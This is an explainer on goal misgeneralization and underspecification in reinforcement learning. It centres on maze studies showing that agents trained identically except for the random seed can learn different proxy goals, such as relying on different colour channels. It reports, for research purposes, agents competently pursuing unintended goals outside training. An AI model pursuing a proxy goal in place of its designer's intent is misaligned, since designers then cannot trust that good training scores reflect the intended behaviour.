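# Why agents trained the same way can learn different goals: random seeds and proxy goals

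## Rewards that fit several goals, and what a random seed changes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The designer chooses the reward, but one reward can fit several goals. Two agents trained the same way can therefore earn the same score in training but pursue different goals in a new situation. Researchers study this under the names goal misgeneralization and underspecification. They often repeat a training run and change only the random seed, the number from which the computer derives its random choices.

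### A yellow line in a maze

In one example, a maze contains a single object, a yellow diagonal line. The maze's layout and the line's position change each episode. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the line and nothing for anything else.

Two goals the agent could learn are "go to lines", which would give 10 points for reaching a line of any colour, and "go to yellow", which would give 10 points for reaching a yellow object of any shape. During training, the agent never meets a line or a yellow object other than the yellow line, so both rules always give the reward at the same step. Any behaviour therefore earns the same total under both. A perfect training score rules out neither goal, and training on more mazes of the same kind would not help to tell which one the agent had learned.

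The two goals lead to different behavior only when the objects change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the yellow line and then placed it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way. This counts as a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

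The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns the same reward in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. Situations like those in training are in-distribution, and others are out-of-distribution. If the designer wants the agent to go to lines, "go to yellow" is a proxy goal, and the maze with the gem is out-of-distribution.

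*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the tie. It calls a training level "non-distinguishing" if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. For example, every maze that contains only a yellow line is non-distinguishing. Such a level gives the agent no reason to stop pursuing the proxy.

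The goals need not tie exactly for a proxy-seeking agent to pass training. Suppose total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and a small share α of the training levels separates the goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within a tolerance ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, the proxy-seeking agent passes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent exists. Their theorem does not establish whether training will find it, and experimental results are mixed. In CoinRun, a video game where the coin normally sits at the far right of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In a maze where the target was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept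 using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

### The wrong goal or no goal

Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal outside the training distribution. An agent that walks straight to the gem can still read a maze and plan a route. In an ordinary breakdown, such as getting stuck in a corner, the agent has lost that ability, and an observer can infer little about any goal from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues argue that the competent failure may be more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

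They also devised a way to calculate this distinction and tested it in a small grid world. For each path, they computed how probable it would be if the agent were heading for a particular cell, and how probable it would be if the agent followed an arbitrary policy with no goal. The resulting probability that the path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the target's former location, and 0.067 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck after starting somewhere else. The method soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so experimenters usually use a cruder test, such as checking that the agent still reaches objects quickly.

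"Goal" in all this is a summary of behaviour, and more than one summary may fit. An agent that runs right in CoinRun could be following "move right" or "move to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues needed a further test, with a wall the agent could pass through, to tell these apart. (It kept going right.)

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, which can occur when the designer's specification is correct, from specification gaming, which results from a flawed specification, such as a badly written reward. In every maze the agent sees, it gets the yellow-line reward for doing exactly what the designer wants, so that reward is correct.

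### What a seed controls

A computer generates "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. The training recipe is everything else that determines a training run: the data or environment, the network's architecture, and the learning algorithm and its settings. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one trained model.

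The draws set the order of the training examples and the initial values of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning they also affect exploration, the random actions through which an agent first finds rewards, so two agents with identical initial weights can soon be learning from different experience. If a program generates the training levels, the seed may also determine which levels it generates.

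So "only the seed changed" can describe quite different experiments. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a maze study, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the training mazes. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot-arm control, the seed affects sampling order and noise for all four policies, but it also sets the initial weights for the two trained from scratch. The other two start from a pretrained network. What the seed changes can also depend on an accident in the code. The training program for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so all three runs in each group saw the same examples in the same order. Agreement between those runs therefore can't show that data order is harmless.

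How much each source matters depends on the system and on what the experimenter measures. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) separated the sources for an image generator, using FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. The models' average FID was about 34.7. The standard deviation between runs was 0.438 when everything changed at once, 0.336 when only the noise injected at each training step changed, 0.294 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.221 when only the data order changed. Three independent sources of these sizes would combine to about 0.50, so the effects overlap.

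They also retrained 24 times with every seed held fixed. The final weights still differed by about 5–6%, because calculations spread over several graphics processors round off in varying order. A fixed seed therefore does not guarantee an identical network, although the differences here barely changed the FID scores.

Earlier work had separated the sources of variation in other settings. In a reinforcement learning experiment, *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found more variation from initial weights than from exploration, and the least from processor arithmetic. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that initial weights and data order contributed comparably to the spread in validation scores. Both papers measured how well models perform their task. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) is more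 informative about behaviour outside the training distribution. It also found that weights and data order were about equally influential. Neither affected in-distribution accuracy, but in the most extreme case, changing only one of them shifted out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90%.

### Many models with one score

The general name for this condition is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training recipe underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. If the recipe selects models on that performance alone, which of them it returns is arbitrary.

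Their simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference, so a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the first weeks as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both give growth of 0.2 per day. But the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. A fitting program that starts its search from a different guess for D can therefore produce a different forecast from the same data.

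D'Amour and colleagues ran what they call "stress tests" on neural networks. They retrained the same recipe several times, confirmed that the models scored alike on ordinary test data, then compared them on inputs built to probe a particular property. In one test, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The effect also depended on the type of corruption, and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened images.

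The pixelation test shows that the copies differ, and a second test in the same work comes closer to showing which features they rely on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, varying the seeds at both stages of training. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how closely each model's handling of "he" and "she" tracked the real share of women in the profession mentioned. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide as the range of 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier work had found across different types of model.

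D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older explanation of such failures, in which a misleading feature really does improve the training score. For example, surgeons' ink marks can help a classifier spot the skin lesions that doctors already suspect. Identically trained models should then share the same defect. Under underspecification, a model can score equally well without the defect, so runs can differ in whether they have it. If runs with matching scores behave differently, the training task did not determine which behaviour they learned. Agreement between runs does not show that the task did determine it, because the training recipe may instead have an inductive bias, a tendency to learn one of several equally good solutions. The yellow-line agents illustrate such a bias. The reward was exactly neutral between colour and shape, yet Langosco and colleagues report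 the same behaviour across multiple seeds.

Seeds can also change an agent's method without changing its goal. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot was trained in simulation to insert a peg, and in some runs it learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again at a better angle. This works in simulation but tends to fail on a real arm, so the researchers trained several seeds and kept the policy that performed best when they added noise to its actions. All the policies had the same goal of getting the peg into the hole, so different behavior between runs doesn't necessarily mean different goals.

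### Making the features disagree

To find out which feature a model follows, an experimenter has to separate features that always went together in training. A cue-conflict test does this by making them point to different answers, as in the maze with a yellow gem and a red line. In the best-known version, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time when trained on images whose textures no longer gave away the object, so the preference for texture depended on the training data as well as the network's design.

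Such percentages can be misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%, though the first barely uses either cue. They also found that one cue is often much easier to see than the other, so an apparent preference may only reflect visibility. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes the same criticism of the original images, in which texture takes up far more of the picture than shape. The criticism also applies to the maze, where Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that lines vanished from the agent's low-resolution view more often than gems did.

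This objection is strongest against claims about what networks in general prefer. It is weaker against a comparison between runs, because every run sees the same lopsided images, so the images alone cannot explain why one run labels an image "cat" and another labels it "elephant". A lopsided test can still hide a difference between runs if one cue is too faint for any run to follow.

Cue-conflict tests on many runs of one recipe bear on whether the runs differ in the goal or feature they follow, and whether anyone can predict the difference. The maze evidence on the first question is mixed. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent preferences, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed could switch an agent's preference. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask a question close to the second, which is whether we can predict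 what an agent will do in environments it has never seen, given how it was trained. Predicting how often a recipe produces a preference is different from predicting the preference of a single run, since someone could know that seven runs in ten will go for colour without being able to tell which seven.

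## A thousand maze agents: colour, shape and the choice of colour channel

Whether a new seed changes the yellow-line agent's choice depends on the test. Langosco and colleagues tested their agents with a red line and a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained the agent hundreds of times and also tried lines of other colours. In some of those tests, agents from different runs made different choices.

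### Lines that vanish from the picture

In two of the other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun and the maze with cheese in the upper right corner, the proxy goal was a direction or a place. They designed the yellow-line maze to rule out such goals. The line moved each episode and no position was more likely than another, so the agent had to find the line by its appearance. After 200 million training steps, the agent usually chose the gem, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

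Agents might be expected to follow colour rather than shape because colour is already in the input. An image reaches the agent as a grid of pixel values, and the network has to learn to combine neighbouring pixels before it can respond to a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention this argument and test whether it explains why agents choose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the original code and settings, and noticed a problem with the images. The game draws a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which the program shrinks to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. In the largest, a square shrinks to a patch two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about 50% of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When an object survived, it was one to four coloured pixels. They therefore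 consider the original result relatively weak, since in about half the mazes the agent's input contained no red line for it to reject. They add that an agent whose goal is often invisible may learn a general search habit, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as learning to approach the line.

Vanishing lines do not explain the whole result, though. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one is visible, choosing at random when both or neither are visible. That agent would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes, well below the 89% that Langosco and colleagues measured.

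### A smaller maze with pure colours

To remove the problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze. It is always 5 by 5 squares, so every object stays visible, and it has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach either object without crossing the other. They also redrew the lines and gems, because in the original game the gem and the line were slightly different yellows and the red line had a few yellow pixels. The new objects come in eight pure colours, made by setting each of red, green and blue to either zero or its maximum. A test episode ends when the agent touches either object.

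The first agent trained on a yellow line in this maze again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the effect does not depend on lines that vanish or on mismatched yellows.

The small maze also made it possible to train many agents. A run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, mainly because the agent needed far fewer steps to learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 1,012 agents. They trained 100 for each of five combinations: a yellow line on a textured, black or grey background, and a red line on a black or grey background. The other 512 were trained on a white line with a black background. Training them all one after another on a single processor would take about 28 days, compared with more than four and a half years in the original maze.

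Within each group, the agents differed only in their random seed. The first 100 agents each trained for 10 million steps, enough for all of them to converge. Every agent then faced the same 1,000 test levels, which it had not seen in training.

### Scoring preference and competence

Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded each agent's preference score and mean episode length in each test. The preference score is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches one object before the other. They used mean episode length to measure competence. A trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps on average, while an agent that moves at random takes about 96.

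Episode length is a rough measure. An agent that does well on most levels but gets stuck on the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek say this rarely happened. A short episode also doesn't always mean that the agent found its goal by sight. When they made both objects invisible, some agents still bumped into one after 38 steps on average, far faster than if they had moved randomly. Those agents must have some way of searching the maze without seeing the goal.

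Even an agent with a complete preference for one object will not get a preference score of 100%, because in such a small maze it will sometimes step on the other object on its way. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treat a score of 80% as a full preference for an object and 20% as a full preference for the other. The 89% from the original maze is on a different scale, because Langosco and colleagues left out the episodes in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

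With 1,000 test levels, the standard error of a score is at most about 1.6 percentage points. If one agent scores 80% and another 20%, random variation in the test levels cannot explain the gap.

A score near 50% is harder to interpret. The agent might be indifferent and go to whichever object is closer, or it might pursue the line in some mazes and the gem in others, depending on some detail of the maze. An average over 1,000 levels would look the same in both cases. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a different simple environment and found that agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues at a given time, but they also describe the choice as often inexplicable.

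### One hundred agents, three lines

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with the game's usual textured backgrounds. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered them a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem and reached it quickly. Several had no preference but were just as competent. On their own, these results would suggest that this training setup produces agents that follow colour, with a few exceptions.

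They then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many now preferred the line to the yellow gem, but others did not, and most agents remained competent. With a blue line, the agents went back to preferring the gem, and some lost their competence.

Many agents rejected the red line and accepted the green one, which is odd if they follow colour or shape as people understand them. An agent that follows yellow should reject both lines because neither is yellow, and one that follows shape should accept both because they are both diagonal lines.

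Measured seed sensitivity, which is how much out-of-distribution behaviour differs between runs of one recipe, can depend on the colour used in the test. These 100 agents behaved nearly alike when tested with a red line but differed when tested with a green one. Langosco and colleagues used a red line, so their agents may have learned different things even though they behaved alike across seeds. Agreement on one cue-conflict test is therefore weak evidence that all the runs learned the same goal.

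### Yellow as red plus green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. The agent receives these as three separate grids, called channels. Yellow has no channel of its own, so pure yellow is stored as 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue channel.

On a black background, the yellow line therefore appears in the same place in both the red and green channels of the agent's input. An agent can find the line using either channel and earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which channel it will use, just as it does not determine whether the agent will rely on colour or shape.

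The tests break this tie, because a red line appears only in the red channel and a green line only in the green channel. The table shows which objects an agent could find on a black background using just one channel.

| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
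| Blue line and yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An apparent preference for shape can come from reliance on the green channel. If an agent relies on that channel and the maze contains a red line and a yellow gem, the gem is the only object it can find. It goes to the gem, and an observer concludes that it prefers colour to shape. If the maze contains a green line and a yellow gem, the agent can find both. If it then goes to the line, the observer concludes that it prefers shape to colour, although the agent has used the green channel in the same way both times. An agent that relies on the red channel would show the reverse pattern, going to the gem when the line is green.

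This account does not explain why many agents that rely on green preferred the green line to the yellow gem. The two are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that just approached bright pixels in that channel would not favour either. Shape is the most likely explanation. A network that learned to find a thin diagonal of bright pixels would probably respond more strongly to another diagonal than to a gem. If so, the channel determines which objects the agent can find, and shape affects its choice when it can find both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through colour. That may well explain why the agents differ from one another, but it does not mean that the agents ignore shape.

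Pure yellow contains as much red as green, yet the red and green lines gave very different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds caused the difference. The game's textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, so an object can stand out better in one channel than in another. On a texture containing some blue, the yellow line can appear as a dark streak even in the blue channel.

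To check, they trained 100 new agents on a yellow line with plain black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines were now much more alike. With grey backgrounds the difference also disappeared, although the agents lost much more of their competence. Since two different plain backgrounds had the same effect, the textures probably did cause the difference. If so, the near-agreement of the first 100 agents in the red-line test was partly due to the maze's textures, which are irrelevant to the task.

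### Red line against green line

In the most direct test of the channel account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered the agents from the black mazes a red line and a green line. Both objects have the right shape, so only colour distinguishes them, and each has half of the right colour. Roughly as many agents preferred red as preferred green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred red lost some competence, while those that preferred green did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the colours of the maze walls, or of the mouse that represents the agent, might explain this difference.

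This is the clearest evidence in the study that a seed can change which feature an agent learns to use, because the agents were all trained the same way and the objects differed only in colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn, based on such results, that an explanation of one model's behaviour may not hold for another model trained the same way with a different seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek next tested whether an agent's channel predicts its apparent choice between colour and shape. An agent that relies on green cannot find the red line, so it should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. They used a linear fit to predict each agent's preference for the gem over the red line from its preference for the green line over the red line. The fit had an R² of 0.56, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.75, so it accounts for 56% of the variance between agents. They call the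 relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

Sampling error is too small to account for the other 44%. Some of it may come from fitting a straight line, since the true relationship could be curved. Some comes from agents that do not fit the channel account. Agents are named after their seeds, and Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel could not have chosen a red line over a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learned to detect the line's shape, with a weaker preference for green. Of the agents they describe, it is the best candidate for a yellow-line agent that follows shape whatever the colour.

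### Five hundred agents and a white line

A white line is bright in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to learn the same task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels for each of 11 pairs of objects, for a total of more than 5.6 million episodes. They then looked for unusual agents by sorting the scores and running programs that detect clusters and outliers.

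Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. The white gem matches the training object in all three colour channels but not in shape, while the yellow line matches it in shape and in two channels. Agent-439 may have followed colour where the others did not, or it may have relied on the blue channel, in which a yellow line on black is invisible. This one comparison is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

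Two other outliers, Agent-56 and Agent-3824, did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow line, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. If each agent had picked a single channel at random, about two-thirds of them would have ignored blue and shown the same indifference. Since these two stood out, most of the other agents must have used blue at least a little. So for most white-line agents, "choosing a channel" seems to mean giving some channels more weight than others.

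Agents with similar preferences could also differ in competence. Agent-410 and Agent-1278 both very strongly preferred blue lines, but in mazes with a red line and a green line, Agent-410 remained competent and Agent-1278 did not. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent whenever both lines were visible in only one colour channel, and it strongly preferred purple lines, which are bright in both the red and blue channels. Agent-9510 lost much of its competence in mazes with two white lines, even though each was an exact copy of the object it had learned to reach.

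With this many scores, a few agents will always look strange by luck. Agent-6406 appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, which would be incoherent. But its scores were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say this circular preference is almost surely a statistical artefact. Agent-439's strong preference is harder to attribute to chance, although a single case gives only a very rough idea of how often the same training method would produce another such agent.

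### The split that the channels do not explain

If seeds matter because they change which channel an agent uses, they should stop mattering when only one channel shows the goal. A red line on a black background appears only in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach such a line and expected no goal misgeneralization. When they then gave these agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem, a result they write that they do not know how to explain.

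The result is puzzling because a yellow line looks the same as a red line in the red channel. An agent that used the red channel and had learned the line's shape should go to the yellow line. An agent that approached bright red pixels should be roughly indifferent between the line and the gem. An agent that consistently pursues the red gem must therefore be reacting to the green in the yellow line, or to something that makes the gem a stronger signal, such as covering more pixels.

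In another test of the same agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek paired a red line with a blue or a green one, and some scores for the red line were above 80%. An agent that could not see the other line would still step on it about 20% of the time, so a score above 80% suggests that the agent was going around that line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may perceive blue and green lines as walls.

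If some agents avoid green, they might also avoid the yellow line, because it is bright in the green channel. The reward for reaching a red line does not specify how to treat a green object, so agents could easily differ in this. The split would then be another effect of colour channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not propose this explanation, and avoidance cannot describe all of the agents. Agent-1983, which had also trained on a red line, competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one.

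The other possibility is that the split is what it appears to be, with some seeds producing agents that follow the line's shape and others producing agents that follow red. The seed would then determine a choice between colour and shape in the ordinary sense. This result comes closer than any other in the study to showing such a choice, but it is ambiguous because the yellow line contains green. The evidence that seeds change an agent's reliance on colour channels is much stronger, because the test with red and green lines holds shape fixed.

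### Initial weights, mazes and encodings

Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not vary the initial weights and the training mazes separately, so their results do not show which of them led one agent to rely on red and another on green. The mazes seem the less likely cause. A trained agent finishes an episode in about 4 steps, so 10 million steps are roughly two million episodes, and chance differences between two sets of mazes should mostly average out. The mazes could still matter if the first few thousand made an agent favour one channel and later training did not reverse this.

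An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues supports the more general idea that the encoding of the input affects which goal an agent learns. Their agent is a mouse in a maze that contains cheese and a dish. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In most training levels, the cheese and the dish are in the same place. The agent's input is a stack of grids, each with a yes or no for every square of the maze. One grid marks where the cheese is, and the researchers varied how many grids marked where the dish is.

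When the dish and the cheese each had one grid, agents tended to go for the cheese even if only a small share of the training levels separated the two objects. Adding grids that only repeated the dish's position made agents from ordinary training significantly more likely to pursue the dish instead. With six of these extra grids, the number in the main experiments, agents from ordinary training reliably learned to pursue the cheese only when at least about 1% of levels separated the objects.

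Abdel Sadek and colleagues report averages over seeds, so this experiment shows a shift in the typical outcome but not the spread between runs. It fits well with the coloured-line results, where red and green each had one channel on a black background and the agents split about evenly between them. Extra copies of the dish gave one goal an advantage in every run. Runs may therefore be most likely to disagree when the input favours neither feature, though neither study tested this directly.

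Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalisations. Few objects in photographs are bright in one colour channel and completely dark in another, so an agent could not rely on a single channel as easily. Coloured lights on a dark background are closer to the maze's conditions, and they would like to see how different self-driving models perceive red, yellow and green in that setting. They also expect more complex visual agents to show a real preference between colour and shape, even if the maze agents do not. Brown and Young, however, found that maze agents generalise more by shape than by colour when red and blue goals each occupy a single channel. They trained only one seed per recipe, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether another seed would have changed the result.

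## Predicting a maze agent's preferences from its training history

Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents, varying the goals or the sequence of goals instead of the seed. They then tried to predict each agent's preferences from its training history alone.

The mazes are grids of 8 by 8 squares, and each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The goal object sits on a random free square. It can be black, red or blue, and its shape can be a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. Some agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and others on one goal and then a second. In some stages the maze also held a distractor, an object other than the goal. An agent that has only seen red crosses is in the same position as the yellow-line agents, because colour and shape always lead it to the same reward.

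For the tests, Brown and Young added green objects, circles and hollow diamonds, which no agent had seen in training. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which can form 276 pairs. Every agent ran 100 episodes with each pair, and in each episode it could reach either object or neither.

### One score per object

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The gap between two objects' scores gives the odds that the agent picks one over the other, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. "Neither" is also an option, with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent is more likely to ignore the object than to pursue it.

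Such scores only work if an agent's preferences are coherent. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agents preferred the higher-scoring object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore ranked objects fairly consistently, even though many of the objects had a colour or shape that was new to them.

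### What the agents preferred

To score a feature such as red, Brown and Young averaged the scores of the objects that have it. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but this depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black goals generalised by shape. The walls are also black, so an agent that approached anything black would keep walking into them.

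Agents still preferred features of earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage histories, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents whose first goal had a different one in its place. The feature scored much higher when it had been part of the first goal.

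When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. For example, an agent that trained first on another red object and then on the red cross came to value red more. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The training curves suggest why. An agent's reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. With some pairs of goals it didn't drop at all, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal and so had little left to learn. This resembles gradient starvation, in which a network learns one feature more slowly because another already predicts the answer. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

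Because of this inhibition, the order in which an agent was trained on two goals could change its final preferences if the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with a simple model. The model has ten adjustable numbers, called latent variables, one for each colour and shape, instead of the real network's 4.8 million weights.

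An object is described by a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The latent variables form a second list, w. A ten-by-ten table of numbers, the saliency matrix S, converts them into a value for each feature. The value of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape:

v = φ · Sw

If the object is alone in the maze, the model gives the agent a probability of eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ) of pursuing it, where v is the object's value. That probability is 50% for a value of 0 and 98% for a value of 4.

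Simulated training adjusts w to make the agent more likely to pursue the current goal. This alone would push the goal's value, v, up forever, so the model also includes a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice. If p is the probability of pursuing the goal, training increases p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy, a measure of randomness, and τ is the weight of the bonus. The slope of this sum with respect to p is 1 − τv, so v stops rising at the target value of 1/τ.

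Every step of this training changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The end point is therefore:

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The term 1/τ − φ · Sw is the shortfall, the amount by which the goal's value is below the target. The rest of the formula spreads the shortfall over the latent variables. The settings of w that give the goal exactly its target value form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in ten dimensions. Training projects w onto this hyperplane, moving w to the nearest point on it. A second stage of training starts from that point and projects w onto the second goal's hyperplane.

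Suppose S is the identity matrix, so each latent variable is the value of its own feature. All values start at 0 and the target is 4. An agent first trains on a red cross. The shortfall is 4, so red and cross each rise by half of that, to 2. The agent then trains on a black cross, which already has a value of 2 because it is a cross. The remaining shortfall is 2, so black and cross each rise by 1, black to 1 and cross to 3. Red stays at 2.

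| Training history | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

This small example reproduces the main experimental findings. Red keeps its value after the goal changes, the shared cross gets stronger, and black ends at 1 instead of the 2 it would have reached alone. Reversing the order of the goals swaps the values of red and black. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, an agent trained in the first order picks red in 73% of the episodes in which it picks either, and an agent trained in the reverse order picks red in 27%. If the second goal had been a black ring, all four features would have ended at 2 in either order.

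The saliency matrix lets some features gain value faster than others. If the entry for cross were 2 and the entry for red were still 1, training on a red cross would give cross a value of 3.2 and red 0.8. Doubling the entry makes the share four times as large, because S acts once when training changes w and again when w is converted into values. The relevant strengths are therefore the entries on the diagonal of SSᵀ. Brown and Young fitted S to the agents' choices and found these strengths for the features used in training:

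| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Diamond is weaker than red, which fits the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond. With the fitted matrix, 56% of the value a red diamond gains in training goes to red. For a red cross, about two-thirds goes to cross, and for a black cross, 87% does.

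The off-diagonal entries describe what Brown and Young call feature confusion, in which training on one feature changes the value of another. For instance, in the fitted matrix, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

### How well the model predicts

The fitted model uses the same 57 numbers for all 298 agents: 55 entries in S, the weight τ and a common starting value. Brown and Young compared it with versions that each change one assumption. They measured error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

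| Model | Error on held-out histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds combinations of features, without feature confusion | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No feature confusion | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

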